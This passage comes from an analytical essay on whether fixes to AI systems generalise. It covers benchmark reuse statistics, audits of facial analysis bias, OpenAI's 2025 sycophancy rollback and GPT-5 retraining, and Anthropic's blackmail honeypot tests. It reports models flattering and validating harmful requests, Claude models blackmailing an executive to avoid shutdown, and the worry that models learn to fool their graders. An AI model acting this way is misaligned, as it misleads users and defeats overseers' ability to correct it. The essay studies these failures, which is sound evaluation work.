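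The theory led many researchers to expect that a decade of reuse had spoiled the best-known image recognition tests. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this by building new test sets for two of them, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet set. The model with the best score on the original ImageNet set fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

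But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and later models gained more on the new images than on the old ones. Each extra point of accuracy on the old ImageNet set came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and the gain was 1.7 points for CIFAR-10. If developers had been fitting their models to the old images, later models should have gained less on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the images that human workers had most often matched to the right label, average accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original set.

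*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later remeasured how often workers accepted each image and found a bias in how the new set had been matched to the old. Correcting for it left only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points of lost accuracy unexplained.

Recht and colleagues could not rule out overfitting that lowered every model's score by about the same amount, which would have left the rankings intact. Ruling it out would require new cases from exactly the same source as the old ones. Organizers of competitions on the website Kaggle had such cases, because they score entries on one set during the contest and keep another for the end. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), by Arora and Zhang, cites a study of about a hundred of these competitions that found little overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI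 Evaluation* (2025) says its authors were "deeply surprised" by these results.

One possible explanation, suggested by Recht and colleagues, is that developers only try a small and fairly similar set of models, which gives them little chance to pick one that scored well by luck. Arora and Zhang estimate overfitting from how long a description of a model would have to be for an expert who knows the field but nothing learned from the test. A model with a short description can't have absorbed much about the test. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), a paper on AI agents that do machine learning research, also cites work showing that reusing a test does less damage when each question has many possible answers.

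Overfitting by selection still happens. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automated searches that try many settings of a model and keep the one with the best score. About 60% of the searches showed no harm from this. Some flexible models, especially CatBoost, were substantially overtuned when the search scored settings on a single held-out set, but using several different splits of the data largely prevented this.

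These results offer only modest reassurance to someone repairing a chatbot. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, whereas a safety test often has only two, harmful and not harmful, and may contain a few hundred prompts. The usual ImageNet models also learned from a fixed training set, while a developer fixing a safety failure may write new training data in response to particular test cases. Training against one measure can also make a held-out measure less reliable.

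Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) say in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a score supports a claim about new cases of the same kind if the test cases are independent of the model, drawn at random from one population and numerous enough. Choosing models based on earlier scores breaks the independence condition. The score can still support the claim, but the margin of error can be much wider. They think the inference is well supported for ImageNet, with some remaining concern about reuse, and they trust the rankings across different image tests more than the scores.

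Someone deciding whether to release a repaired system usually needs an absolute score, such as "the new version does this less than once in a thousand conversations", rather than a ranking, such as "the new version is safer than the old one". Even the ranking is less reliable than ImageNet's if the developer used the test cases to fix only one of the two versions.

### What zero failures show

The best result a safety test can give is no failures at all, and its meaning depends on the number of cases. If a system fails at a rate p, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is the one-sided 95% upper bound:

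p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. For 20 cases, the exact bound is 13.9%, so a system that fails about one time in seven could still pass all 20. For 520 cases, the bound is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174.

The bound assumes that the developer did not keep trying until a version passed every case. Suppose ten successive versions all fail 13.9% of the time, and the developer tests each on 20 new cases. The chance that at least one version passes all 20 is 40%, even though no case is reused and no version is better than the last.

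It also covers only the population from which the cases came. Twenty clean answers to one prompt put an upper limit on how often the system fails on that prompt. Results from twenty random prompts in a collection of old failures are evidence about that collection, but not about users' conversations unless there is a separate reason to think the two are alike. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an extreme case. If all the harm is concentrated in a kind of request that is very rare in the test but very common in use, a clean test is compatible with almost any rate of harm in use.

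Kaur, who works at the research lab of the security company APIsec, also calculated how many clean cases a developer needs to support various claims. Each column in this table gives a failure rate that the developer wants to argue against.

| Claim after zero failures | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The failure rate has some 95% upper bound | any number | any number | any number | any number |
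| The odds move twofold towards the safer system | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A system this bad would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds move tenfold towards the safer system | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds move a hundredfold towards the safer system | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 cases. That is enough for every claim in the first column but only the first two in the second. For the rarer failures, it gives only an upper bound.

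The arithmetic is correct, but "the safer system" in Kaur's comparison is only one that fails at half the stated rate. A tenfold shift in the first column therefore favours a failure rate of 1 in 200 over 1 in 100, which should not reassure someone who considers 1 in 200 unacceptable. If the comparison were with a system that never failed, the same shift would take 230 clean cases instead of 458.

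The table's figures also depend on a fixed rule for what counts as a failure and on roughly independent cases. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one well tends to handle the others well. Kaur gives a standard correction, which divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts count as only about 153 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

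It can also be unclear whether a case is a prompt or a single response. Anthropic sampled five responses from its model Claude 2 to each of 328 held-out prompts, and reported that 4 of the prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates from this that between 0.33% and 3.09% of such prompts can produce a harmful response. The share of responses that are harmful matters more to users, but it can't be worked out from the published figures.

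After a fix, the table applies only to fresh cases, because repeating the same test is not a severe test of whether the repair is general, however many clean answers the system gives.

Kaur generalises the formula by replacing the failure rates with the chances that the test will produce a failure under each of two hypotheses. A test that separates the hypotheses well needs very few trials. Kaur considers an expert attack that succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. One failed attack shifts the odds ninefold towards the acceptable model, the same as a pass on MacDermott's test. A set of fixed prompts that exposes an unsafe model once in a thousand tries would need about 4,400 clean answers to shift the odds as much. The two percentages are hard to know, and Kaur recommends measuring the first on a model known to have the fault. For a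 repair, the developer could deliberately make a narrowly repaired model, by training a copy only on the failed cases, and see how often it passes.

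## Facial analysis systems audited twice on the same faces, 2018 to 2020

As a graduate student at MIT, Joy Buolamwini noticed that several commercial facial analysis programs could not find a face in photographs of her. When they did find one, they consistently got her gender wrong. MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems* describes how this led her to test such programs systematically. The companies then changed their software, and she and a colleague ran the same test again. Later research tried some of the systems on new faces, which was close to a fresh test.

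### The first audit

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) examined gender classification software, which labels a photographed face "male" or "female". They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and named the set the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on a six-point scale, which Buolamwini and Gebru divided into lighter and darker halves. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the set, or about 270 people, compared with 4.4% of IJB-A, a US government benchmark from 2015.

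In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through services sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product is called Face++. Overall, the services got between 88% and 94% of faces right. But the error rate for darker-skinned women was 20.8% for Microsoft, 34.5% for Face++ and 34.7% for IBM, while the rate for lighter-skinned men was at most 0.8% for any of the three.

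The errors might have come from the photographs, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, whose parliament published good portraits of both lighter- and darker-skinned members. Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and none of the other members, so differences between the countries' photographs could not fully explain the errors.

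Buolamwini and Gebru were more careful about the underlying cause, suggesting that darker skin might go along with face shapes, or with ways of presenting as a woman, that were rare in the companies' training data. Better handling of dark skin would not be a general repair if the software had mainly learned to associate women with long hair.

### What the companies changed

Buolamwini and Gebru sent the three companies their paper with company names removed on 19 December 2017, and published the results with the names included in February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after the December notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190.

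Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson system, told the MIT Media Lab that the new IBM model used half a million images "with balanced types" and a different neural network. He said IBM had been working on it for eight or nine months and it wasn't "specifically a response to her paper", although IBM had checked it against her benchmark. If he was right about the timing, the work began around May or June 2017, half a year before IBM received the paper.

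Microsoft announced in June 2018 that it had reduced errors by up to 20 times for people with darker skin and by nine times for women. It blamed the training data, which it said needed a wider range of skin tones, hairstyles, jewellery and eyewear. According to Biometric Update's *Microsoft retrains facial recognition AI to better recognize gender across skin tones*, the company had also collected new data, improved the classifier and revised its own benchmark datasets. Corbett and Vanian (2018) noted in *Microsoft Improves Biased Facial Recognition Technology* that Megvii had not commented publicly by then.

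### The second audit

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) reran the *Gender Shades* benchmark on 21 August 2018. They added Amazon and a small facial recognition company called Kairos, neither of which was in the original audit. The table gives the percentage of faces each service misclassified.

| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 |
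|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 6.2 | 0.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5 | 4.1 | 9.9 | 1.6 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 | 12.1 | 4.4 |
| Amazon | no test | 31.4 | no test | 8.7 |
| Kairos | no test | 22.5 | no test | 6.6 |

These changes are too large to be due to chance, so the new versions were clearly better on these faces. Microsoft's service, for example, went from about 56 mistakes on darker-skinned women to about four. All three services still made the most errors on darker-skinned women and the fewest on lighter-skinned men, and IBM's got one in six darker-skinned women wrong.

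IBM ran its own copy of the audit and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, a tenfold improvement on the first audit's 34.7%. The outside auditors found only a twofold improvement. Raji and Buolamwini traced the difference to a scoring rule. IBM counted only the answers in which its software had at least 99% confidence, whereas the auditors counted whichever gender the software rated more likely. In the 2017 test, IBM's software gave confidence scores near 100% for lighter-skinned people, but its scores for darker-skinned women ranged from about 75% to 100%. If the new model behaved similarly, IBM's rule excluded many of the faces that the model was most likely to get wrong. The 3.46% figure might be useful to a customer who also ignores uncertain answers, but it isn't comparable with the figure from the first audit.

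The auditors' rule has a smaller weakness of the same kind, because they left out any face for which a service gave no answer. A new version that stopped detecting the hardest faces would therefore have scored better without improving at the task. Buolamwini's first experience with these programs, when they failed to detect her face, suggests that this is plausible.

### What Amazon and Kairos can show

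Raji and Buolamwini wanted to know whether publicly naming a company makes it fix its product. Before-and-after figures for the named companies aren't enough to show this, because facial analysis might have improved everywhere between 2017 and 2018 as better data and methods spread. But in August 2018, the error rates of Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, were much closer to the named companies' 2017 rates than to their new ones, so whatever had improved Microsoft's and Megvii's products had not reached every seller.

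Amazon and Kairos are a weak comparison group. There were only two companies, and nobody had tested either in 2017, so they might have improved a great deal from even worse results. Raji and Buolamwini accept that they can't draw any conclusion about how fast the two were improving. They chose Amazon because it was promoting its software to police, and Kairos because it had publicly discussed *Gender Shades*. Kairos therefore knew about the problem and had responded to it in print, so it is a poor example of a company that the audit had not affected. If Puri's account is correct, public naming can't have prompted IBM to start work on its new model, though it may have hurried the release.

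Amazon's and Kairos's results show that the portraits were still hard enough in 2018 for a commercial product to fail on them. But even with a perfect comparison group of this kind, we could not tell whether the repairs were general. If one named company had retrained its software on a wide range of faces and another had only adjusted it to suit these 1,270 portraits, both would have beaten Amazon on the benchmark.

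### Did the companies fit the benchmark?

Raji and Buolamwini themselves wrote that the published paper contained everything a company needed to rebuild the benchmark, and that the improved systems might be overfitted to it. They later stated that nobody had shared the benchmark publicly or with any company before the second audit. That is hard to reconcile with *Gender Shades*, which invites readers on its first page to download the dataset. In any case, the portraits came from government websites, and IBM had made its own version of the benchmark.

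So the companies could have trained on the faces in the test. IBM's results are evidence that it didn't, or at least not with much effect, because a model that had learned these portraits would not get 17% of the darker-skinned women wrong. IBM did check its model on the benchmark and may have used the result to choose between versions, but reusing a test this way usually distorts the results less than training on it.

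The same argument doesn't work for Microsoft and Megvii because their scores are too good. Microsoft's description of new data and wider retraining is plausible, and an improvement of about 14 times for darker-skinned women on the parliamentary portraits is consistent with what it announced. But a developer who had added several thousand official portraits of African politicians to the training data could have described the work in nearly the same words. None of the companies published the composition of its new training set. Raji and Buolamwini found no description from Megvii at all, but they searched only English-language company blogs and American media and could easily have missed a statement in Chinese.

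A repair could also be narrow even if it used none of the test faces. The portraits show cooperative people facing the camera in steady light, with neutral or smiling expressions. Buolamwini and Gebru chose easy pictures deliberately and expected higher error rates on ordinary photographs. A service could therefore have become very good at official portraits while still making many mistakes on snapshots, and finding out required a test on different pictures.

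### New faces and other tasks

In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) used photographs of celebrities to test facial analysis services from Microsoft and Amazon, which the earlier audits had covered, and added Clarifai. They also tested tasks other than identifying gender, including estimating a person's age.

In gender classification, the gaps in accuracy between groups were small for Microsoft and Amazon but reached 19.10 percentage points for Clarifai. Microsoft's result is much better evidence of its repair than the second audit was, because a small gap on celebrities would have been unlikely if Microsoft had only fitted its software to the parliamentary portraits. Clarifai's result shows that a commercial gender classifier could still do badly on the celebrity photographs, which might otherwise have been too easy to reveal anything. The Amazon and Kairos results in the second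 audit were mainly evidence about why the companies had acted, whereas Clarifai's result helps show how far the repair extended, because it comes from a test on new faces.

Amazon's result is also encouraging, since its service had misclassified nearly a third of darker-skinned women in August 2018. The size of its improvement is less certain because nobody had run the 2018 version on the celebrity pictures. The companies' training data may also have included photographs of these celebrities, as famous faces are common in such collections. The pictures would then be less new to the systems than they seem, though the same could be true for Clarifai.

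On the age task, however, Microsoft and Amazon both had gaps of about 29 points. A buyer who took Microsoft's improvement to mean that its facial analysis now worked about equally well for everyone would have been badly wrong.

It is less clear whether the age gap counts against the repair of gender classification. If the original fault was that the software was trained on too few darker-skinned faces of any kind, adding such faces should have helped with age too. If the fault was in the examples of men and women used to train gender classification, there was no reason to expect the repair to affect age. The age gap might also have been wider before, since there is no earlier figure for these faces. The result does rule out the broadest claim, that the companies had removed whatever made their products work unequally for different people.

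Raji and colleagues argue that the scope of an audit shapes what companies repair. Auditing one task, a few groups of people and a few named companies puts pressure on those companies to fix a specific fault, which is probably why the first audit was so effective. It also gives them a reason to improve only on that task and for those groups. The results in *Saving Face* fit this argument well. Microsoft and Amazon, whose gender scores had already been published, did well on gender but badly on age, which the earlier audits had not measured. Clarifai, which had no published gender scores, did badly on gender. But with only three companies, other explanations are possible. Microsoft and Amazon are far larger than Clarifai and may have had better gender classifiers for that reason, and age may be harder to judge evenly from a photograph.

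*Saving Face* also discusses the problems with widening the training data. In response to *Gender Shades*, IBM built a dataset called Diversity in Faces from openly licensed pictures on the photo-sharing site Flickr. The people who had uploaded them had no way to consent to appearing in a facial recognition dataset. A company can thus make its software more accurate for a group by collecting pictures of that group's faces without permission.

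### Independent testing and the fate of the products

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests facial recognition algorithms, found in 2015 that nine gender classification algorithms were between 1.8% and 12.5% less accurate on women than on men. NIST used people's country of origin as a proxy for ethnicity, but none of the ten places it covered was in Africa or the Caribbean, so the test was unlikely to find the fault that *Gender Shades* reported nearly three years later.

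A 2019 NIST study tested 189 algorithms on a different task, verification, in which software decides whether two photographs show the same person. Raji and Buolamwini cite it as a warning against assuming that progress on gender classification carries over to other tasks. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones, and NIST regularly found the highest rates among African-American women. A false match can do much more harm than a wrong guess at gender, for instance when police use the software to look for a suspect.

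The study shows that unequal performance was still widespread on verification, a closely related task, more than a year after the three companies released their fixes. It does not show that any company's 2018 repair had failed, because it covered most of the industry, did not repeat the gender test, and can't show how the same algorithms would have done on verification before *Gender Shades*.

Further tests of the original products soon became harder. Raji and colleagues report that IBM removed facial analysis from its service in September 2019 and that Kairos put its own behind a paywall. In June 2020, during the protests over racial justice in the United States, IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its software for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to police until a federal law regulated it. In 2022, Microsoft announced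 that it would also retire its gender classifier and age estimates.

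## ChatGPT's sycophancy: a score used as a training reward, and a check on live traffic

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that made the chatbot too quick to flatter its users and agree with them, a fault AI researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. That August it launched GPT-5, a new model trained to be less sycophantic, and published two measurements of the improvement, one from prepared messages and one from new conversations with real users.

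### The April 2025 update

OpenAI released the update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the new version not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a case from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger".

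OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. It gave a more specific account on 2 May. OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, each answer gets a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new reward and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

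An experiment supports the claim about users. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with one of two modified versions of GPT-4o. People who got the sycophantic version rated its answers 9% higher in quality and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. The other version had instructions to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable, so the study doesn't show how people would rate a fair chatbot.

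OpenAI's pre-launch tests did not include one for sycophancy. Its offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to prepared prompts, generally looked good. In an A/B test, a small group of users tried the new version while others kept the old one, and the first group seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive signals from users.

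The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to earn those ratings. A model that had learned to please people at the expense of honesty would probably do well on the test, even though the conversations in it were new.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. A rollback is easy to trust because it removes whatever the update added, but it can't remove a fault that the older version already had, and GPT-4o was somewhat sycophantic before April. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues used four posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all four, the top-voted verdict was that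 the writer was in the wrong, but the November 2024 version of GPT-4o had sided with the writer.

### The offline score

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, describes the longer-term fix. OpenAI took conversations representative of ChatGPT's real use, scored the model's responses for sycophancy, and used that score as a reward in training. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) also mentions adding examples that would normally lead to over-agreement and teaching the model not to over-agree.

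The offline test used a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and might draw out a bad response. Lower scores are better. The latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145, and GPT-5's fast version, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052. (One sentence in the card swaps these two scores, but the table is right.) GPT-5's slower version, which reasons before it answers, scored 0.040. OpenAI's launch post reports the same result as a fall in sycophantic replies from 14.5% to less than 6%, so the score is probably the share of replies judged sycophantic.

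This is a 64% fall, which is unlikely to be due to chance unless the test was very small. OpenAI doesn't give the number of messages, but with 200 independent ones, a gap this large would arise by chance in only about two of every thousand tests. So the result is good evidence that GPT-5 behaves differently from GPT-4o on messages like these.

It is much weaker evidence of a general repair because the test closely resembles the training reward. Both start from conversations like those in real use, and both score the model's responses for sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't say whether it kept the test messages out of training, or whether the same grader (the person or program that assigns scores) was used for both. If the messages and the grader were the same, the test repeated what the model had practiced in training. If OpenAI held the messages back, the result is also evidence that the model hadn't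 merely learned good answers to particular prompts.

OpenAI compared GPT-5 with the latest GPT-4o, not with the version it had withdrawn in April, and the card doesn't report a score for the withdrawn version. Testing that version would have shown whether the new test detects the failure that prompted it. Kaur recommends this kind of check on a known faulty model. A score of 0.4 would suggest that the test can detect the sycophancy users noticed within a weekend. If the withdrawn version had instead scored about 0.145, like the version that replaced it, the test would have missed that sycophancy.

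### The live measurement

OpenAI also compared gpt-5-main with the latest GPT-4o on real traffic in early A/B tests. In a random sample of responses, sycophancy was 69% less common with gpt-5-main among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI called the measurement preliminary.

This is a better test than the offline one because the conversations were new and came from the product's users, so it doesn't depend on a set of prompts resembling real use. The two models were also in use at the same time, so a change in what people were asking about is unlikely to explain the difference. The improvement was slightly larger in live use than in the offline test. If the repair had been narrow, most of the improvement should have disappeared.

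These conversations were similar to the training material, though, since OpenAI had chosen that material to represent real traffic. They are comparable to Pizzochero and Ratti's unseen slides from the same hospital. This matters less for a product with as many users as ChatGPT, because most of the harm or benefit occurs in typical conversations. But a random sample of responses will contain few from rare situations, such as when a user is in a mental health crisis or has been arguing with the chatbot for an hour.

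The percentages also give only the relative change. A 75% fall could mean that sycophantic responses went from 4 in 100 to 1 in 100, or from 4 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. OpenAI gives neither the starting rates nor the number of responses in the sample. It also doesn't define sycophancy precisely or say who or what decided which live responses were sycophantic.

### When the same grader trains and tests

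Reinforcement learning needs scores for a very large number of responses, so another AI model probably supplied the sycophancy reward. OpenAI used AI graders in several other tests in the same card. It could naturally have used the same grader, or one with similar instructions, on the live sample. If it did, the live check applied the same or similar judgement to new conversations.

A grader misses some sycophantic responses. Ignoring false alarms, the rate it reports is

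measured rate = true rate × share of sycophantic responses that the grader detects

Suppose that 10% of the old model's responses are sycophantic and the grader detects 80% of them, so the measured rate is 8%. Training rewards the new model for honest responses and for sycophantic ones that the grader misses. If 5% of the new model's responses are sycophantic and the grader detects only 40% of them, the measured rate is 2%. The measured rate has fallen by 75%, but the true rate has fallen by only 50%. Testing on new conversations can't reveal the difference, because the grader misses the same kinds of sycophancy in them.

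If sycophancy hadn't fallen at all, the share detected would have had to drop from 80% to 20% to produce the measured 75% fall. That seems unlikely for a fault as blatant as ChatGPT's in 2025, so sycophancy in live use probably did fall substantially. Users' reactions also give some evidence, independent of any grader, that ChatGPT's manner changed. According to Surge AI, some complained after GPT-5's launch that it was stiff and robotic, while GPT-4o had been more personable. Less flattery would explain the complaint, but so would a loss of ordinary friendliness.

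*GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the system card, is more pessimistic about the long run. It argues that penalizing sycophancy teaches a model to hide it, which makes it more dangerous, although making the obnoxious kind subtler is a large improvement for now. MacDermott had the same worry about training on a test. It is especially relevant here because sycophancy can itself be a way of exploiting an evaluator. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as tailoring their responses to quirks in the people who evaluate them. An automated grader gives the model different quirks to exploit. Nothing in the card shows that GPT-5 exploited them, but its two results would look much the same if it had done so to a moderate degree.

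OpenAI could have reduced this doubt by having people score a sample of the live responses without knowing which model wrote them. It did something similar for factual errors. People independently checked claims that the grader had extracted and agreed with it 75% of the time, and OpenAI found on inspection that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people did. The card reports no such check for sycophancy. OpenAI also knew that automated graders can be unreliable, since it noted in a footnote to its launch post that the default grader in another benchmark often mis-scored responses. A human check would also have been practical. Surge AI used 490 paid evaluators and 850 conversations in a double-blind study of why people found GPT-5 worse or better than GPT-4o.

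### Tests with other definitions

A grader that applied OpenAI's definition perfectly could still miss behaviour that other people call sycophancy. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 studied open agreement with a user's factual or logical errors, while only one studied subtle deference to a user's abilities. Nearly all of the 106 experts they surveyed considered sycophancy a significant problem, but the experts disagreed about whether softened criticism or a comforting tone counts. The choice of definition can also reverse a model's ranking. SycEval, a benchmark of factual rebuttals, ranked Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model tested, while another benchmark, ELEPHANT, ranked it as the least.

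In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) use ELEPHANT to measure excessive preservation of the user's "face", or desired self-image. They gave eight models about 3,000 requests for personal advice and compared the answers with human ones. The models offered emotional validation in 76% of cases, compared with 22% for humans, and accepted the user's framing of the problem in 90%, compared with 60%. GPT-5 was not among the eight models, but Ye and colleagues cite later ELEPHANT results as evidence that it is still substantially sycophantic when people ask for advice, despite the improvement OpenAI reported.

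*FIGS* (2026) objects that ELEPHANT treats warmth as sycophancy. In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna wrote replies meant to be as cold as possible. The replies passed ELEPHANT's three main scorers, but most failed a separate *FIGS* measure of whether a reply validates the user appropriately. A developer could therefore improve a model's ELEPHANT score just by making the model colder, and ordinary kindness may partly explain GPT-5's poor result.

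The objection has less force against ELEPHANT's test of moral conflicts, which presents the same dispute from each side, because a model can be warm without telling both the person at fault and the person wronged that they were not wrong. In the final version of the paper, 11 models did this in 48% of cases on average. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found something similar when they gave 11 models, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o, 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models cleared the writer in 51% of cases on average. They could answer only with one of two labels, so no grader was needed. But both figures are averages over many models, so they are weak evidence about GPT-5 and don't show how far it had improved on GPT-4o.

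OpenAI's later work suggests that the August training left related problems in GPT-5 unsolved. The system card had described emotional dependency and distress as areas still under research. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an update made with help from more than 170 mental health experts had reduced responses that fell short of its standards in such conversations by 65–80%. Failing to recognize distress is not quite the same fault as flattery, though.

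Sycophancy can be defined more strictly in mathematics, because a false statement is false whatever the user believes. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) altered problems from 2025 competitions to make 504 plausible but false theorems, then asked ten models to prove them. GPT-5 produced a supposed proof in 29.0% of cases, the lowest rate of the ten, compared with 46.6% for OpenAI's earlier o4-mini. An automated judge classified the answers and agreed with human labels on 95% of a sample of 250.

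GPT-5's lead over o4-mini may come from better mathematics, since it solved 58.2% of the original problems and o4-mini solved 43.8%. On the problems that required a proof, GPT-5 accepted the false version 47.7% of the time when it had failed to solve the original, and 21.5% of the time when it had solved it. The first figure probably includes many cases in which the model did not notice the error, but the second is harder to explain that way. The comparison is also weak evidence about the repair, because o4-mini was a small reasoning model, not the GPT-4o that had flattered people in April.

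A fixed set of messages can't show what happens when a user keeps arguing. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI model to play a confidently mistaken user who answers each reply with a new one-sentence argument, for up to 25 turns. Half of the 200 opening questions rest on a false fact and half on a stereotype. The tested model fails only if it asserts the false claim or stereotype as a general truth, without conditions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 judged the replies and agreed with a human annotator on 88 of 100 turns.

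GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model released after GPT-5, had failed on 25% of the false facts by the fifth turn and 65% by the twenty-fifth. Both figures include two questions on which it did not give the correct position at the start. On the stereotypes, it had failed on none by the fifth turn and 20% by the twenty-fifth, so a five-turn test would have missed all of those failures. Few users would argue for 25 turns, but those who do may be the most attached to a false belief.

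These results are strong evidence against the broadest claim, that OpenAI had removed the tendency to give in to users, but they don't show that the 2025 repair was narrow. Terra is a later model, and it did better than the three other commercial models Tang and colleagues tested, one of which failed on 97% of the false facts. Terra's 65% is a real improvement, on a task quite unlike OpenAI's test, if GPT-4o would also have failed on 97%, but if GPT-4o would have failed on 65%, the later training made no difference to this kind of sycophancy. Running the same conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5, and using a judge from another company, would help settle which is true.

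## Claude's blackmail: the same low score from two kinds of training

In 2025, Anthropic reported that its Claude models often resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios where they faced a shutdown. A year later, it described several ways to train out this behaviour. Two of them gave Claude Sonnet 4 about the same low score on the scenarios, but only one improved its behaviour on a broader assessment.

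### The scenarios

Anthropic's researchers wrote the scenarios by hand to tempt a model into doing harm. In the best-known one, the model is an assistant at a fictional company and can prevent its shutdown by blackmailing an executive. In one version, its stated goal is to serve American interests, and the company emails it reads show that Kyle, the man about to wipe it, is having an affair.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report on a later model, says that every leading model in the original study was surprisingly likely to choose blackmail. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's short account of the repair, reports that Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail up to 96% of the time. Anthropic had designed the scenarios as stress tests, and said at the time that it had never seen Claude do anything comparable in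 the real world.

Researchers call such a test a honeypot, because it offers the model a tempting way to reach its goal by doing something wrong. Anthropic later added two more kinds, one where the model can sabotage a competing AI's research and one where it can frame a user for serious crimes.

### Looking for the cause

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the longer technical account, considers three explanations for the blackmail. Anthropic's safety training might have rewarded it by accident. Other training, such as practice at coding, might have produced it as a side effect. Or the safety training might have left a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned earlier from ordinary text, including science fiction about hostile AIs.

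They favour the gap. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats without tools, whereas in the honeypots the model reads and sends emails on its own. In one version of the sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. That makes sense if safety training had shaped the character called Claude more than the model underneath. But the model still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude, so the name explains only part of the problem.

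The rest of the evidence is weaker. Better training data lowered the blackmail rate, but a fix can work even if the explanation behind it is wrong. The model's behaviour also kept improving during reinforcement learning, which Kutasov and colleagues treat as evidence against both of the other explanations. But that run used only tasks meant to make the model harmless, so it is evidence that the safety training was not rewarding blackmail, but it could not have revealed a side effect of training on code.

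The diagnosis determines which other cases a general repair should improve. If Claude lacked safety training for acting on its own, the fault should also appear in many situations unrelated to blackmail.

### Training on near-copies of the test

For the first kind of training, Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the honeypot tests, and the model responded to them. An AI judge picked out about 10,000 responses in which the model had not misbehaved, and the researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate these. The training set came to about 30 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The model's average rate of misbehaviour on the three honeypots fell only from 22% to 15%.

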